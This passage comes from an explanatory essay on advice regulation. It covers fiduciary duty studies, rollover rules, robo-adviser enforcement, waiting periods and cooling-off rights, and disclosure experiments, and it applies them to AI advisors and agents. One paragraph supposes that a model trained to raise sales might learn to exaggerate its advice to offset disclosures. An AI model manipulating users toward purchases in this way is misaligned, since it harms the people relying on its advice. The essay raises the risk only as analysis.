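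This variation helps to separate self-interest from ignorance, because an adviser who was only ignorant would have no reason to give worse advice when the mistake earned them money. The advisers often reinforced errors that were profitable to them. In half of the visits, they strongly pushed the customer towards actively managed funds, which charge higher fees than index funds, and they encouraged index funds in only 7.5%. They recommended active funds even to customers who arrived with a good portfolio.

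Schoar reports that advisers with a fiduciary duty gave better and less biased advice than those registered only as brokers, and were less likely to move customers out of index funds. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the researchers could not control which advisers owed a fiduciary duty, as they could with the portfolio each auditor presented. People who care more about their clients may choose to work under the stricter standard.

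*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the duty itself. Registered investment advisers owe a federal fiduciary duty everywhere, but state courts differ on whether brokers owe one under common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. The study used these differences and records of individual sales of deferred annuities, which start paying an income some years after purchase. It concentrated on counties near state borders, where buyers on either side are likely to be similar.

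The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year, which is $500 in the first year on the nurse's $200,000. If her savings would otherwise grow by 4.75% a year, the higher return would add about $25,000 after 20 years. An earlier draft of *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* puts Americans' retirement savings at almost $30 trillion, much of it in complex products sold through advisers, so a quarter of a point adds up to a lot of money.

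Bhattacharya and colleagues also found evidence of two ways the duty achieves this. It may raise the fixed cost of doing business, for example through compliance staff, so that some firms leave and the average quality of those remaining changes. It may also make bad advice more expensive, because the client can sue over it. In their simulations, the quality of advice kept improving as the duty became stricter, though results for rules stricter than any in the data depend heavily on the model being right.

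The US Department of Labor tried to impose the duty in 2016 by issuing a rule that would have made brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement accounts. Egan, Ge and Tang studied the rule's effect on variable annuities in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2022). Using market-wide sales data, they estimated that sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. After the department proposed the rule, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%, and insurers made low-expense ones relatively more available.

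The Labor Department's rule applied nationwide at once, so this study has no unaffected states for comparison, and other market changes may explain part of the fall. But the drop in sales of expensive products is what one would expect if commissions had been driving those sales. The drop also began before the rule had fully taken effect, which suggests firms changed what they sold as soon as they expected to have to defend it.

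### Whether small savers lose access to advice

Opponents of stricter duties argue that such duties make small accounts unprofitable, so people with modest savings get no advice. The Pinpoint Policy Institute's *Biden's 2024 Fiduciary Overreach Vacated* (2026) makes a version of this argument against the Labor Department's most recent rule, which it describes as a threat to the options of "everyday Americans saving for retirement".

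The evidence supports part of the objection. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that a fiduciary duty reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%. That figure counts firms rather than savers, and some of the clients could go to the remaining brokers or to registered advisers, who already owed the duty.

A rough calculation shows how harmful the loss of advice would have to be to outweigh the better returns. Assume the worst case, in which 16% of clients go without advice because nobody takes them on, while the other 84% gain 0.25 points a year. The average client is then worse off only if each unadvised client loses more than

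0.84 × 0.25 / 0.16 ≈ 1.3 percentage points a year.

Someone who would otherwise leave retirement savings in cash for decades could easily lose that much, but a saver who already holds index funds would lose nothing, and the Boston advisers would probably have moved that saver into something worse. The calculation also treats all clients alike, whereas firms may drop the smallest accounts first. The studies therefore make it unlikely that the duty harms savers on average, but they do not show whether it harms the poorest.

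Insurers can also change their products. Those that Egan and colleagues studied shifted towards cheaper annuities, so a saver who could no longer buy an expensive annuity might still find a broker selling a cheaper one.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Schoar notes that Germany made advisers explain in detail how they earned their money, with no noticeable effect. She worries that Britain's ban on commissions from fund companies could drive out independent firms or produce new kinds of side payment. She prefers a fiduciary duty under which advice is judged by whether it was sound when the adviser gave it, so that clients cannot sue merely because the market fell. An AI advisor's answer could likewise be judged by what the user had told it and what was known at the time.

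### The Labor Department's rules on rollovers

The Labor Department regulates retirement advice under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, often called ERISA. A fiduciary under ERISA may not take a commission that depends on the advice unless a specific exemption permits it, which makes this duty stricter than the one in the Investment Advisers Act. The crucial question is who counts as a fiduciary. Under a test from 1975, a person who gives investment advice for pay is one only if all five of these conditions hold:

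1. The person advises on the value of investments or recommends buying or selling them.
2. The person does so on a regular basis.
3. The person and the client have a mutual agreement or understanding about the advice.
4. They understand that the advice will be a primary basis for the client's investment decisions.
5. The advice fits the particular needs of the client's plan or account.

The nurse's broker would probably escape under the second condition, because the broker met her only once, to sell her the annuity. The test therefore suits irreversible decisions poorly. A client who receives advice every month can notice that it is bad and dismiss the adviser, but someone who rolls over a life's savings does so once and learns too late. A person might consult a chatbot every week and so easily satisfy the condition, although the maker would probably deny in its terms of use any mutual understanding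 that the user would rely on the chatbot.

The department has tried repeatedly to bring one-off rollover advice under the duty. Its 2016 rule covered such advice but let sellers keep their commissions if they signed a contract to act in the client's best interest. The client could enforce that contract in court. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in March 2018. The court held that Congress had reserved the word "fiduciary" for relationships of trust and confidence, and that an ordinary sale is not one. In 2020 the department reinterpreted the old test so that a rollover recommendation could count as regular advice if it began a continuing relationship.

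The Retirement Security Rule followed in 2024 but never took effect. Two federal judges in Texas suspended it nationwide, then vacated it in March 2026 after the Trump administration dropped the Department of Labor's opposition in court, as Mealey's *With DOL Dropping Opposition, 2024 ERISA Fiduciary Rule Is Vacated* (2026) reports. Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* reports that on 18 March the department reinstated the 1975 test and the earlier exemptions, and withdrew its 2020 reinterpretation of the test.

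The department does not plan to write a replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026). InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups* (2026) reports that the judgment left Regulation Best Interest and the states' best-interest standards in place, so the nurse would still have some protection. The state standards matter most for fixed annuities, which pay interest at a set rate. These are generally insurance products, not securities, so Regulation Best Interest does not cover their sale.

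### How automated investment services carry the duty

Companies that run automated investment services, or robo-advisers, such as Betterment and Wealthfront, already register as investment advisers and owe customers a fiduciary duty for the advice their software gives. The customer provides their age, income, goals and tolerance for loss. An algorithm then picks a portfolio, usually of low-cost index funds, and rebalances it.

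In 2017, SEC staff issued guidance on how the duty applies when a client may never speak to a person. The company should explain in plain language what the algorithm does, what assumptions it relies on, when it might fail and how much humans oversee it. Its questionnaire must collect enough information to support the recommendation. If a client asks for both no risk and maximum growth, for example, the service should point out the contradiction or have someone follow up. The company also needs to test the algorithm before and after putting it into use and monitor its performance.

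The SEC has enforced these duties against automated advisers much as it would against human ones. In 2018 it penalised Wealthfront for telling clients that it would monitor their accounts for trades that can cancel a tax benefit. Wealthfront did not monitor for these trades, and they occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in its tax strategy.

In a larger case, Charles Schwab advertised a robo-adviser with no advisory fee but put part of every portfolio in cash, which Schwab's own bank held and lent out at a profit. According to the SEC, Schwab set the amount of cash so that the service would earn at least as much as it would have by charging a fee, while telling clients that a disciplined investment method determined the amount. In 2022 Schwab agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. A client with a tenth of a $200,000 account in cash who gave up four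 percentage points of return on that cash would lose $800 a year, compared with $500 for an open fee of 0.25%.

These cases show that regulators can apply a fiduciary duty to software, but robo-advisers are unusually easy to regulate. They ask fixed questions and choose from a short list of portfolios, so an examiner can work through the possible recommendations. Most of their recommendations are also reversible, since a client can sell an index fund within days, though they may owe tax on the sale. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed questionnaire, usually isn't run by a registered adviser, and will discuss the nurse's rollover, annuity and mortgage in one conversation.

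### The withdrawn rule on predictive software

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule for conflicts like the one at Schwab. It would have applied to brokers and investment advisers that used software to predict, guide or direct investors' behaviour. This included trading apps that prompt customers to buy as well as systems that recommend portfolios.

A firm would have had to examine each such system, and any reasonably foreseeable use of it, to see whether the system took the firm's own interests into account. If it did, the firm would have had to decide whether this put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's and, if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. A brokerage whose model ranked annuities partly by commission could have removed commission from the model, or shown that including it did not change the ranking to the buyer's disadvantage.

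The proposed rule's main departure from existing law was that disclosing a conflict would not have been enough. The SEC argued that a firm may be unable to explain a complex model's conflicts in a way customers can use, and that software can quickly repeat a slanted prompt to many people. Experiments on human advisers also cast doubt on whether disclosure protects clients. The rule would also have required testing, which suits software better than people because a broker cannot forget what each product pays. A firm can run a model twice on the same thousand clients, with and without the commission data, and compare the recommendations.

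The proposal passed by three votes to two, and the industry strongly opposed it. Its definition of the technology was so broad that it could have covered a spreadsheet or a simple retirement calculator, and firms would have had to review even low-risk systems. Opponents also objected to abandoning disclosure and consent for software alone, when American securities law had relied on both for decades. A human adviser could have lawfully made a conflicted recommendation by disclosing the conflict, but disclosure would not have made the same recommendation lawful if it came from a program.

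A narrower definition could have answered the first criticism. The second is harder to answer, although the SEC could reasonably hold software to a stricter standard if its conflicts are easier to test for and remove. In June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others and said that any future rule would need a new proposal. Brokers and advisers that use predictive software remain subject to Regulation Best Interest and the Advisers Act. The rule proposed in 2023 would not have covered the maker of a general-purpose chatbot unless its service already required it to register as a broker or adviser.

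## Waiting periods before sterilisation and cancellation rights after a sale

Duties of loyalty and suitability rules try to improve advice. Lawmakers can also give people time to reconsider it, before or after they act. When Congress was drafting the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, the House of Representatives wanted lenders to explain a loan secured on the borrower's home at least three days before the deal. Negotiators from the House and Senate replaced this with a right to cancel within three days after the deal and gave no reason in their report, as Sovern (2014) recounts in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*.

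The switch did limited damage to borrowers because the two sides can unwind a loan. The lender gives up its claim on the house, and each side returns what it has received. If a surgeon sterilises a woman on Monday and she changes her mind on Wednesday, a right to cancel might spare her the bill but would not undo the operation. If a rule had made the surgeon wait until Thursday, she would have changed her mind before the operation took place.

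A cancellation right can also work as a delay, because many sellers don't deliver until it has expired. A customer who cancels in time then loses nothing. But if a builder knocks down a wall on the first day, cancelling the contract doesn't restore it.

### The 30-day wait before sterilisation

The American waiting period for sterilisation is a response to coercion. *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* reports that almost 70,000 people were forcibly sterilised in the early twentieth century, and that disabled, Black and Indigenous people were heavily over-represented. By the 1970s, the federal government was paying for such operations. The Indian Health Service, a federal agency, sterilised Native American women without their knowledge or informed consent, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*.

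In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama arranged the sterilisation of two sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had marked the consent form with an X. In the lawsuit that followed, *Relf v. Weinberger*, a federal district court found in 1974 that poor people had agreed to sterilisation under threat of losing welfare benefits. The government first required a 72-hour wait between consent and surgery, then extended it to 30 days in rules issued in 1978.

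Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, receives federal money for a sterilisation only if the patient is at least 21, is mentally competent and has given informed consent. For this funding, the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also requires at least 30 days, but no more than 180, between consent and surgery. The minimum wait falls to 72 hours if the patient gives birth prematurely or needs emergency abdominal surgery. The State of Oregon's *Sterilization Consent Guide* explains that, for a premature birth, the patient must still have signed at least 30 days before her due date. The table shows how these rules work for a woman due to give birth on 1 June who wants the operation straight afterwards.

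| Form signed | Baby born | Will Medicaid pay for the operation at the birth? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | 1 June | No, the form expired after 180 days |
| 20 April | 1 June | Yes, 42 days have passed |
| 20 April | 5 May, prematurely | Yes, she signed 42 days before her due date and over 72 hours ago |
| 10 May | 1 June | No, only 22 days have passed |

The rule also addresses the threats in the Relf case. Shortly before operating, the physician must tell the patient that she will lose no federal benefits if she refuses, and must certify on the form that this was done, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A parallel rule imposes the same 30-day wait on other federally funded health programmes, but neither rule applies to a woman with private insurance.

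### Regret and unmet requests

Regret is common enough to justify some caution, especially for younger women. A surgeon can sometimes reconnect the fallopian tubes, but the reversal is expensive and often fails. The US Collaborative Review of Sterilization followed more than 10,000 women after tubal surgery. Hillis and colleagues used its data in 1999 to estimate that 20.3% of women sterilised at 30 or younger would express regret within 14 years, compared with 5.9% of women sterilised after 30.

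This comparison is between women of different ages rather than between women who did and did not wait, so it cannot show whether the 30-day wait prevents regret. The wait may not prevent much, because many of the events that make a woman want another child, such as a new relationship, happen years after the surgery.

The wait is easier to justify as protection against pressure. It stops a doctor from getting a valid signature from an exhausted woman in labour and operating the next morning. Defenders can also point out that coercion continued after the 1970s. *Contraception need and available services among incarcerated women in the United States* describes 148 unapproved sterilisations of California prison inmates between 2006 and 2010, and some of the women later said they had felt pressured.

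Critics of the wait point to women who want the operation and don't get it. Between 30% and 50% of American patients who ask for sterilisation after giving birth leave hospital without it, which amounts to more than 350,000 patients a year, according to *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests*. Several studies found that the most common reason was the lack of a valid Medicaid consent form. Hospitals also postpone operations because of anaemia, obesity or a shortage of operating rooms, and some patients ask to defer, so abolishing the wait would not meet every request. The counts of missing forms also don't distinguish women who had second thoughts about signing from women nobody asked in time.

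For some of these women, the delay leads to a different irreversible event, another pregnancy. *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* cites a study of high-risk patients who could not get the operation after giving birth. Within 27 months, 17% of them became pregnant again. The rate may be different for healthier women, but another pregnancy could be especially dangerous for these patients.

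The waiting period also burdens some patients more than others. A patient must sign the consent form during pregnancy to have the operation before she leaves hospital, so the rule favours those who see a doctor early and regularly. *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception* notes that poorer women and women from ethnic minorities are less likely to get the operation they want, and names the waiting period as one plausible reason. Even regular appointments may not be enough. *Documentation of prenatal contraceptive counseling and fulfillment of permanent contraception* points out that doctors short of time do not always raise contraception.

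A woman who misses the chance to be sterilised in hospital may lose the insurance that would pay for it later. In *A qualitative analysis of Medicaid beneficiaries perceptions of prenatal and immediate postpartum contraception counselling*, a 35-year-old called Crystal explains that her pregnancy coverage would pay for a tubal ligation but would end at her six-week check-up. The coverage that replaced it would pay only for an intrauterine device. If she had signed the consent form on the day she gave birth, she would have had 12 days between the end of the waiting period and the end of her coverage to find a surgeon. Most states have since extended pregnancy coverage to a year, which makes this problem rarer.

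The evidence supports separating consent from labour, but not a fixed wait of 30 days. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists is more flexible about prisoners, although it considers sterilising them appropriate only very rarely. It looks for good documentation that the woman asked for the operation before she went to prison, and warns that a total ban would override some women's genuine wishes. Medicaid could similarly accept a request in a patient's earlier medical notes when the official form is late. The notes would show that her wish had lasted, which the 30-day wait is meant to test.

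### How often buyers cancel

Cancellation rights came to the United States from Britain, where Parliament created them for hire-purchase agreements in 1964. American lawmakers mainly had door-to-door sellers in mind, because a customer could walk out of a shop but could not easily get rid of a persistent salesman at home. The lawmakers expected that the effect of the sales talk would wear off within three days of the visit, and that buyers would then cancel bad purchases.

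Sovern tested this expectation in 2010 by having research assistants call 1,875 businesses, nearly all home improvement contractors or gyms. Two hundred agreed to answer, and 155 said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Of the businesses that gave notice, 35% reported that no customer ever cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% said that at least 10% of their customers cancelled.

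These are sellers' recollections, and about nine in ten of the businesses did not take part. Sovern suspects that those that answered treat customers better than those that refused, in which case the survey missed the sellers the law was aimed at. In 1981, two surveys for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had also found few cancellations. In one, none of the people who had bought from door-to-door sellers, at product parties or at work had used the agency's three-day cancellation rule. In the other, direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

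The right may still have value even though few buyers use it. Most buyers in the 1981 consumer survey were very satisfied and had no reason to cancel. Sovern also acknowledged, in an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), that sellers might be offering better deals because customers can back out. But 81.8% of buyers in the 1981 survey received their goods only after the three-day cancellation period, so although they had time to calm down, they had to decide whether to cancel before seeing what they had bought.

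Buyers who do have doubts must still act on them, and people tend to keep what they have. Sovern cites an experiment in which researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap them. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had been given. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* that researchers at Deakin University in Australia found a similar reluctance to cancel. Customers with a cooling-off period stayed with their choice even when the alternative was subjectively better, and around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask if they still wanted to opt in.

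How the seller gives notice seems to affect whether customers cancel. In Sovern's survey, 53% of the businesses that gave only a written notice said customers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also mentioned the right aloud. One seller avoided mentioning it because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Sovern did not assign businesses to either practice, so part of the difference may come from the kind of seller who chooses to mention the right. Still, requiring a spoken notice would cost little. More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered the question said the right to cancel had cost them little or nothing.

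### The pause before car dealers may sell GAP insurance

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tried a rule that a sale goes ahead only if the buyer acts again. It applies to guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance, which car dealers sell alongside the car. If a thief takes a car that cost £20,000 and the motor insurer pays its current value of £14,000, a GAP policy can cover the missing £6,000. In 2014 the FCA found that customers got back only £10 in claims for every £100 they paid dealers for this insurance. Of the people who bought it from a dealer, 59% had not thought of doing so before the day of the sale.

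Since September 2015, a dealer has had to give the customer written information about GAP insurance, including that other firms sell it, and then wait two clear days before completing the sale. A customer who wants to buy sooner can contact the dealer the next day, but no policy is sold if the customer does nothing.

FCA economists measured the effect with sales records from 41 firms, covering two years on either side of the change. Brauner, Charles and colleagues (2018), in *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention*, compared GAP insurance with cover for damaged tyres and wheels. Dealers sell both products, but the pause applied only to GAP insurance. Sales of the two had followed similar trends before September 2015, so the economists assumed that they would have continued to do so and calculated

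effect of the rule = change in GAP sales − change in wheel-cover sales.

The rule reduced dealers' GAP sales by an estimated 19% (range 16% to 23%). Actual sales fell by only 6% in the first year, from 1,012,000 policies to 946,000, but car finance was growing rapidly and sales would probably have risen without the rule. On the central estimate, dealers sold about 220,000 fewer policies that year than they otherwise would have. The estimate would be too high if dealers compensated for the pause by promoting wheel cover more.

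The FCA had expected most of the lost customers to buy a cheaper policy elsewhere, but at most 13% of the lost sales moved to other sellers. The rest seem to have gone without cover. Some may have needed it, though the FCA had good reason to think many did not. It estimated the benefit to consumers at £26 million to £28 million a year, against continuing costs to firms of about £1 million a year and a one-off cost of £5 million to £8 million.

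The study cannot separate the effect of the pause from that of the written information, which began on the same day. In a survey of 1,000 car buyers, people remembered the information better than the extra time, but generally found the extra time more useful. Nearly two-thirds of those who had bought from a dealer thought they had completed the purchase on the day the dealer first mentioned it. Some dealers may have ignored the rule, or customers may have made up their minds that day and forgotten the later step.

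The pause had little effect on prices. The economists estimated that dealers' prices were 2% to 3% lower than they would have been without it, and advised caution even about that. In 2024 insurers with 80% of the market agreed to suspend sales at the FCA's request, according to CMS's *GAP insurers agree to suspend sales following FCA concerns over fair value*. The FCA's *Simplifying the insurance rules* (2025) describes GAP insurance as still providing poor value and postpones until 2026 a decision on whether to change the GAP rules. The pause had helped some people avoid a bad product, but the FCA had to deal with the sellers directly to protect those who still wanted it.

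### Handgun waiting periods

American handgun laws provide evidence about impulsive, irreversible acts. Many states have at some point made buyers wait, typically two to seven days, to receive a gun after buying it. A right to return the gun for a refund would be useless because it could not undo a shooting. These laws don't involve an advisor, so the evidence only concerns whether a delay can give an impulse time to pass.

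Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, used every change to these laws between 1970 and 2014. They compared deaths in states that changed their law with deaths over the same years in states that did not. In simplified form, they estimated

ln(death rate) = state effect + year effect + βW + γB + controls,

where W is 1 if the state has a waiting period and B is 1 if it requires background checks. The state effect absorbs lasting differences between states, and the year effect absorbs changes that affect the whole country equally. The controls include poverty, income, alcohol consumption and the age of the population.

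Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or roughly 36 deaths a year in an average state. The researchers got the same estimate when they looked at the Brady Act, a federal law that forced 19 states to introduce waiting periods between 1994 and 1998. Those states had not chosen the policy, so a local trend is less likely to explain both the law and the fall in deaths.

Killings by other means did not rise significantly, so people who had to wait for a gun do not seem to have used another weapon instead. This also weakens the objection that delay leads to deaths by leaving people unable to defend themselves, since those deaths would appear in the totals. But the Brady Act introduced background checks along with the wait, and the model can separate their effects only because some states had one without the other. An earlier study by Ludwig and Cook found no clear effect on homicides.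 It classified 16 states differently and counted some as newly affected when they already had a waiting period.

The evidence on suicide is weaker. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11% in the main analysis, but this result did not hold when Luca and colleagues allowed each state its own long-term trend. Some of their estimates also suggest that some people switched to other methods.

### When delay helps and when it harms

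A waiting period works best against haste and pressure, provided both fade before it ends. Anger often passes within days, and a door-to-door salesman eventually leaves. A prisoner asked to consent to sterilisation is still surrounded by the same staff after 30 days, so waiting does little to make her consent freer. An AI advisor can also remain present throughout the wait. If it recommended the purchase and the user spends the two days discussing the decision with it, the pressure continues.

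When a delay is meant to help people who lack information, its length should depend on when they can get that information. Two days are enough to compare insurance prices, but a three-day cancellation period is of little use to a buyer whose goods arrive after a week.

Delay is dangerous when the person's condition is getting worse, and *Winters v. OpenAI* concerns advice to put off medical care. Delay can also make people miss an opportunity. A compulsory 30-day wait starting in late January 2018 would have made a steelworker miss the February deadline for leaving the British Steel scheme, even if he was one of the minority for whom a transfer was right. A rule can reduce this risk by starting the waiting period early, as Medicaid does when a patient signs during pregnancy, but the remaining harm then falls mostly on people who see a professional late. An exception for emergencies does not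 help them, because they are late for an ordinary reason.

### Confirmation steps for AI agents

An AI agent that can buy things or move money may remove delays that nobody designed, such as the time spent finding a form or waiting for an office to open. A developer could restore some of that delay by making the agent ask for confirmation before it completes a transaction. None of the studies described here tested this, and the people they observed bought, signed or cancelled for themselves. Developers can therefore use the results to help design a confirmation step, but not to predict how well it would work.

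A button that appears immediately after the recommendation would probably do little, because the user's state of mind would not have changed. A stronger version, based on the GAP rule, would have the agent prepare the transaction and then drop it unless the user returned after a set time and asked for it again. The request would have to come from the user, because letting the agent confirm its own proposal would defeat the purpose of the wait.

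Such a pause makes more sense before a pension transfer, or a payment to a stranger that the bank may be unable to recall, than before a grocery order. The agent would also have to check for deadlines, because the delay could itself cause an irreversible loss.

Agents could make cancellation rights more useful too. Some of the Australian customers reconsidered only when the seller contacted them, and most sellers don't want to make that call. An agent working for the buyer could record the cancellation deadline, wait for the goods to arrive if time allowed, and then ask whether the buyer still wanted them. A maker that earned a commission on the sale would have less reason to have its agent ask.

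## Disclosure of conflicts and disclaimers in advice

A company whose AI agent earns commission on a purchase could tell the user about the commission and let them decide how much weight to give the advice. Disclosure is a popular remedy, partly because it lets advisors continue much as before. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy against conflicts of interest includes disclosure.

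AI companies also give users other kinds of warning, which all tend to be called "transparency". The table separates four messages that the bus driver might receive before he gives up his pension.

| What the user learns | Example | How the user could respond |
|---|---|---|
| How the advisor earns money | "We receive a fee if you transfer" | Allow for a bias towards transferring |
| The advisor is a machine | "You are chatting with an AI system" | Stop assuming that a qualified person is answering |
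| The advice may be wrong | "This answer may contain mistakes" | Check the answer before acting |
| Nobody will pay for a mistake | "You will have no right to compensation" | Use a licensed adviser when a mistake would be expensive |

None of these messages can replace another. If the driver knows that he is talking to a machine, he may trust it more, because he assumes it has nothing to sell. He cannot learn from a general warning about mistakes which way the advice is biased. Even if he knew all about the company's fees, he might not realise that he would have no claim if the transfer went wrong.

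### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosing a conflict of interest protects the person who receives the advice. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in full. The researchers recruited 147 students and randomly made each one either an advisor or an "estimator", who had to guess the value of the coins in a jar. They used six jars, and each round went as follows:

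1. The advisors examined the jar closely. They also knew that it held between $10 and $30.
2. Each advisor wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each estimator.
3. The estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and wrote down a guess.

An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing if the error exceeded $5. Some advisors earned money on the same scale, so they gained from accurate advice. The others earned more the further the estimator's guess exceeded the true value, from $1 for a guess that was just over 50 cents too high to $5.50 for one that was more than $5 too high. Half of the estimators with these conflicted advisors knew nothing about the arrangement, while the rest read about it in a large,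 bold note under the advisor's suggestion. At the end, everyone received $7.50 plus their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

The jars held $18.16 on average. The table gives the average results per round.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
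| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the conflicted advisors inflate their suggestions by another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict departed from the advice by only about $2.50 more than those who did not know. Their errors were 30% larger and they earned 21% less, while their advisors earned more.

The increase in errors is statistically clear (p < 0.01), but the fall in earnings is borderline (p = 0.052). People also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice could push a guess towards the truth by accident. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but the estimators lost money because their individual guesses were so scattered.

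Cain and colleagues then ran a version of the experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. On average, advisors without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to disclose their conflict suggested $255,394. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly when they knew about the conflict, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. The evidence that disclosure can worsen advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the person advised.

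### Why disclosure can backfire

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examine two reasons why advisors might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. The strategic reason is that an advisor who expects the client to discount the advice inflates it to compensate. The moral reason is that most advisors feel some guilt about misleading a client, and may feel less once the client has been warned.

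Clients find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated the US population and other quantities after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low, and others read a vaguer warning that its source might have been trying to influence them. Neither warning significantly reduced the suggestion's effect on their estimates.

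A chatbot presumably feels no guilt that disclosure could relieve, but its advice could still become strategically exaggerated without the AI company planning it. If the company trains a model to increase sales and then adds a disclosure that lowers them, further training will favour wording that restores sales. Employees who set the sales targets may also feel that the disclosure has dealt with the problem. The coin-jar and house-price experiments used only human advisors, so they cannot show how likely this is.

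Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired strangers as advisor and chooser in *The Burden of Disclosure*. The chooser had to pick one of two lotteries and could see all the prizes. In a pre-test, 98% of people preferred lottery A, but most of the advisors would win a prize only if the chooser picked B. The researchers made some of these advisors disclose this conflict of interest in writing at the top of their advice.

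When advisors recommended option B without disclosing their interest, 53% of choosers took it. When advisors disclosed their interest, 81% took it, even though they trusted the advice less. With more valuable prizes, the figures were 36% and 82%. The choosers still thought option A was more attractive, but they felt uncomfortable turning down an advisor who was watching them decide.

A similar experiment on passengers, described in the Los Angeles Times, produced the same pattern. Only 8% chose a lottery when they received no advice, compared with 20% when a man recommended it and 42% when he added that he would get a bonus. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *Insinuation Anxiety*, attribute such results to a fear that refusing the advice would look like accusing the adviser of bias. They found this fear whether the disclosed conflict was large or small, and whether or not the law required the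 disclosure.

This pressure is probably weaker with a chatbot, because the user decides alone and no one is visibly disappointed. Insufficient discounting does not depend on another person's presence, so it is more likely to carry over to AI advice.

### When disclosure helps

Who discloses the conflict affects how often people follow the advice. In another of the lottery experiments, some choosers learned of the conflict from the researchers' written instructions instead of from the advisor. Of those advised to take the worse lottery, 52% did so, compared with 84% when the advisor made the disclosure. But 52% is close to the 53% who followed the advice without any disclosure in the first experiment, when the prizes were nearly the same. Disclosure by the researchers seems to have avoided the extra pressure to follow the advice but given little protection against the bad advice.

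Sah and colleagues also found that people felt less pressure when they could decide in private or change their minds later. A cooling-off right may therefore be more useful to someone who bought from an adviser in person than to someone who bought alone on a phone.

Clients may take an advisor's disclosure of a conflict of interest as evidence of honesty. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) tested a remedy in which advisors added that the law required them to disclose the conflict, and people then discounted the advice more. A chatbot could easily include the same statement.

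Disclosure can improve the advice too. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure reduced bias where advisors believed their profession put clients first, and increased it where they believed self-interest was normal. If this holds outside the laboratory, disclosure works better alongside a duty of loyalty than in place of one. Having to disclose commissions may also lead some advisors to turn them down.

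Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the encouraging results apply to medicine. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the advisor is lying. A doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe in its drug, which makes bias much harder for the patient to detect. A field experiment by Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, supports their caution. Disclosures sent by post taught patients about their doctors' links with industry, but the researchers concluded that disclosure is no panacea for getting patients to allow for bias in their decisions.

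### The decline of medical disclaimers

Early chatbots often began a medical answer by saying they were not doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how the use of such disclaimers changed in models released between 2022 and 2025. They asked each model 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, three times each, and searched the answers for disclaimers. They also tested models on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin.

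The share of AI answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, gave none. The 26.3% figure is uncertain because only one model represents 2022, but the later decline appears across several companies' models.

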